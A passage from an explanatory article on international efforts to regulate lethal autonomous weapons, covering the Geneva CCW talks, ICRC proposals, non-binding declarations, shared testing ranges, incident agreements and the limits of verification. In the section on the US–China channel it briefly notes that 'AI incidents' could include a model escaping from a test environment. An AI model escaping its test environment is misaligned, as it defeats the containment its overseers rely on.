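Israel opposed the first of these provisions because the law requires only a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available before an attack. The United States called the provision redundant. Austria replied that the provision had long been in the text without objection and merely reflected existing law. Even a reasonable estimate depends on knowing the drone's error rate, though Israel may be right that commanders don't have to foresee everything.

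The deletion about changed software matters just as much in practice. Existing law still requires states to review new weapons, but the report no longer says explicitly that they should repeat the review after an army retrains a drone's target recogniser.

### Which weapons the report covers

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by an operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said before the report was adopted that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. As in the American directive, a weapon may fall outside the description if an operator chooses a particular group of targets, but not if the operator chooses only a category.

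On this reading, the artillery-hunting drone is clearly autonomous. The US Senate committee's bill might exclude it because the operator designates a "target class". A capability test also makes it harder to avoid the rules by claiming that soldiers always keep the autonomous mode switched off.

The description may be too broad in another way. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together", so a distant sensor that might supply a target could count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. Sari doubts that governments have agreed on what they meant.

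China has proposed a far narrower definition in these talks, covering only weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn in ways people did not expect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such thresholds exclude most weapons already in use or close to it. A ban based on this definition would restrict China very little.

### Bans that do not depend on tests

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however well they perform in tests. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

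A government could answer the first argument with evidence that its weapon reliably recognises surrender. The argument about who will acquire the weapon is harder to answer with tests, because a weapon that works perfectly for a careful army may work just as well for a militia that wants to kill civilians. A ban that applies regardless of test results would resemble the 1997 mine treaty, which bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that meet the 1996 self-destruct limits.

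If autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban would lead to more mistaken attacks. The ICRC would limit that harm by allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A bus would be off limits because it may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. The rule would permit the artillery-hunting drone but forbid one that looks for propane tanks at a gas station. The artillery-hunting drone could still mistake a harvester for a gun, so the ICRC also wants testing in realistic and varied conditions.

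Another state would find these limits difficult to check before an attack, because a drone's owner can switch it from attacking lorries to attacking people by changing the software that processes its camera images. After an attack, investigators could sometimes tell which objects the software was meant to detect, as they did with the unencrypted Russian drones.

### A night of edits in November

By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the weakened report a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. Türkiye wanted no treaty. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, had to decide whether to start negotiations.

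Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority then supported negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia spent the following days weakening the proposal, and its supporters made repeated concessions to win them over. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

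Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The work will continue, but Russia, the United States or any other party can veto the result.

The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) concludes that supporters of a treaty must pursue it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments wrote both the 1997 mine ban and the cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW so that no single state could block them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set testing standards for the states that joined and might discourage companies from supplying those that didn't.

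A treaty on autonomous weapons probably would not bind the armies that matter most. Russia, the United States, Israel and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Lithuania left it in 2025 because it wanted the weapons to deter Russia. A treaty without Russia would not have directly affected the drones in Zaporizhzhia. It could still influence American weapons if allied governments refused to buy or host those that did not meet its standards.

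### Declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

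The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. China joined a general call to action at the first summit in 2023 but did not endorse the more detailed document of 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

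Other states cannot check whether a government has kept these promises, because governments don't have to share their test results. The United States endorsed rigorous testing in 2023 and broke no agreement when it cut most of the posts in its test office two years later. The declarations are more useful to officials and legislators who want their own government to test properly, because they can point to a commitment it has already made.

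### Shared ranges and standards

Allies could test each other's weapons. NATO members already do this with small-arms ammunition at regional test centres, so that one country's soldiers can safely fire another's cartridges. A shared range for autonomous weapons could include harvesters, decoys, jammers and people dressed as civilians or surrendering soldiers. If five countries used the same drone with the same software, each could contribute 600 mock attacks to reach a combined 3,000.

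Countries could test drones at the range without revealing their software. A country would bring a sealed drone, the hosts would choose the scenes, and everyone would see which objects the drone attacked. The hosts would have to change the scenes often, or companies would train their software to recognise the range.

Allies could check compliance fairly well if they also agreed to identify the software. A computer can reduce any program to a short code, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Testers would record the hash of the version that passed. An ally that later bought the drone could recalculate the hash to check whether it had received the same version, without reading the program or the images that trained it.

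### An incidents agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and some ships collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required their ships to keep out of each other's way and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Their navies exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships or missiles either side could have.

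Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in 2021. For example, two rival navies might agree that autonomous boats will keep a certain distance from crewed ships, show a recognisable signal, and never point a weapon at them outside combat. If a boat broke the rules, its owner would have to explain what happened.

Compliance would be much easier to check than under the other options, because the rules cover behaviour that the other side can see. A captain can measure how close a boat came without access to its software. The navies could also build a modest safety record together. If they logged 400 encounters in a year and the boats came too close in 6 of them, the violation rate would be 1.5%. Each navy would have its own count of encounters and violations, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other's word.

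The record would provide little evidence about behaviour in war, because it would cover how boats pass other ships, not how they choose targets, and the two sides would probably stop cooperating once they began fighting. A government that owns a boat could also lie about the cause of an incident, either by blaming the software for deliberate intimidation or by claiming that a software failure was an intended warning. The agreement should therefore hold the owner responsible for the boat's behaviour, whatever the cause.

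### The US–China channel

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "AI incidents" could include a model that escapes from a test environment as well as a drone that fires on the wrong ship. The governments do not appear to have published a definition of the term, a deadline for reports or any duty to share data.

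Even a simple communication channel could help in the first hour after an accident. If an American drone boat rammed a Chinese patrol ship because of a software fault, Washington could tell Beijing so before Beijing decided how to respond. This works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

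Neither government could use the channel to check what the other said. Later, after talks in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither country could check compliance with such an agreement either, because it could not tell from outside whether the other's officers had considered a target for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds.

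### What inspectors could find out

Even if rival states agreed on a maximum error rate, random checks could not confirm that serious errors were rare, though they could expose a drone with no working timer or one that often attacked dummies of people. If inspectors chose 20 drones at random from a depot, flew them at a neutral range and saw none attack the wrong object, they could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below about 14%. They would need to test 3,000 drones without an error to bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, and few armies would hand a rival that many to study.

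An army could also change its software after the inspectors left. Under nuclear treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which take time to build and are hard to hide, but an army can copy a new program onto thousands of drones in a day. A hash would reveal the change if inspectors could return without warning and trusted the computer that calculated it, but the army being inspected would own that computer.

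Governments are unlikely to open their weapons' software to inspection. Before the Geneva group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other exporters of armed drones have the same commercial reasons to refuse, and every army must worry that a rival would search the code for weaknesses.

Flight records are a more realistic subject for a treaty. An army could send a neutral body the hash of each drone's record soon after the flight and keep the record itself secret. If investigators later obtained the record, they could recalculate its hash and prove that nobody had altered it since. The number of hashes would also show roughly how many flights the drones had made. An army could still leave out a flight that went badly, so investigators would have to compare the list with wreckage, radar tracks and reports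 from people on the ground.
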